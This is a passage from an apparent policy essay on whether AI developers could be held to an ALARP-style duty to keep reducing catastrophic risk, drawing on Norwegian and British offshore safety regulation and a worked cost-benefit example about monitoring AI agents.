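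The last alternative is a duty to keep reducing risk, in place of a fixed limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, presents the ALARP principle as a way to avoid a problem in judging catastrophic risks. If a model could cause human extinction, the harm appears infinite, so even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite and the developer could never show that the risk was acceptable. Under ALARP, the developer would instead show that it had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

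Norwegian operators must reduce risk further unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. If AI developers had the same duty and the possible harm were infinite, no cost would be out of proportion, and they would have to take every conceivable precaution, including not building the model. If the harm is finite, the duty depends on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that monitoring a developer's AI agents costs 400 million dollars a year and that the catastrophe it might prevent would cost 50 trillion. If monitoring lowers the yearly probability by 1 in 100,000, it is worth 500 million a year and the developer must adopt it. If it lowers the probability by 1 in 10 million, it is worth 5 million, and the developer may refuse even under the British factor of six, which requires spending up to six times the benefit. There is no accident record from which to estimate which figure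 is closer.

A workable duty would therefore have to rely mainly on good practice and on a written account of the measures the developer considered and rejected, as in British safety cases. It would also need a regulator able to hold up a release when the account is poor. The duty's main weakness is that a developer could argue that a three-month delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, and that the delay was therefore grossly disproportionate. An offshore operator can cite the cost of a delay too, but it cannot plausibly claim that delaying its platform would make the rest of the shelf more dangerous. Unless the law said whether developers may count the behaviour of their rivals, negative ALARP would be stronger in AI than it has ever been offshore.
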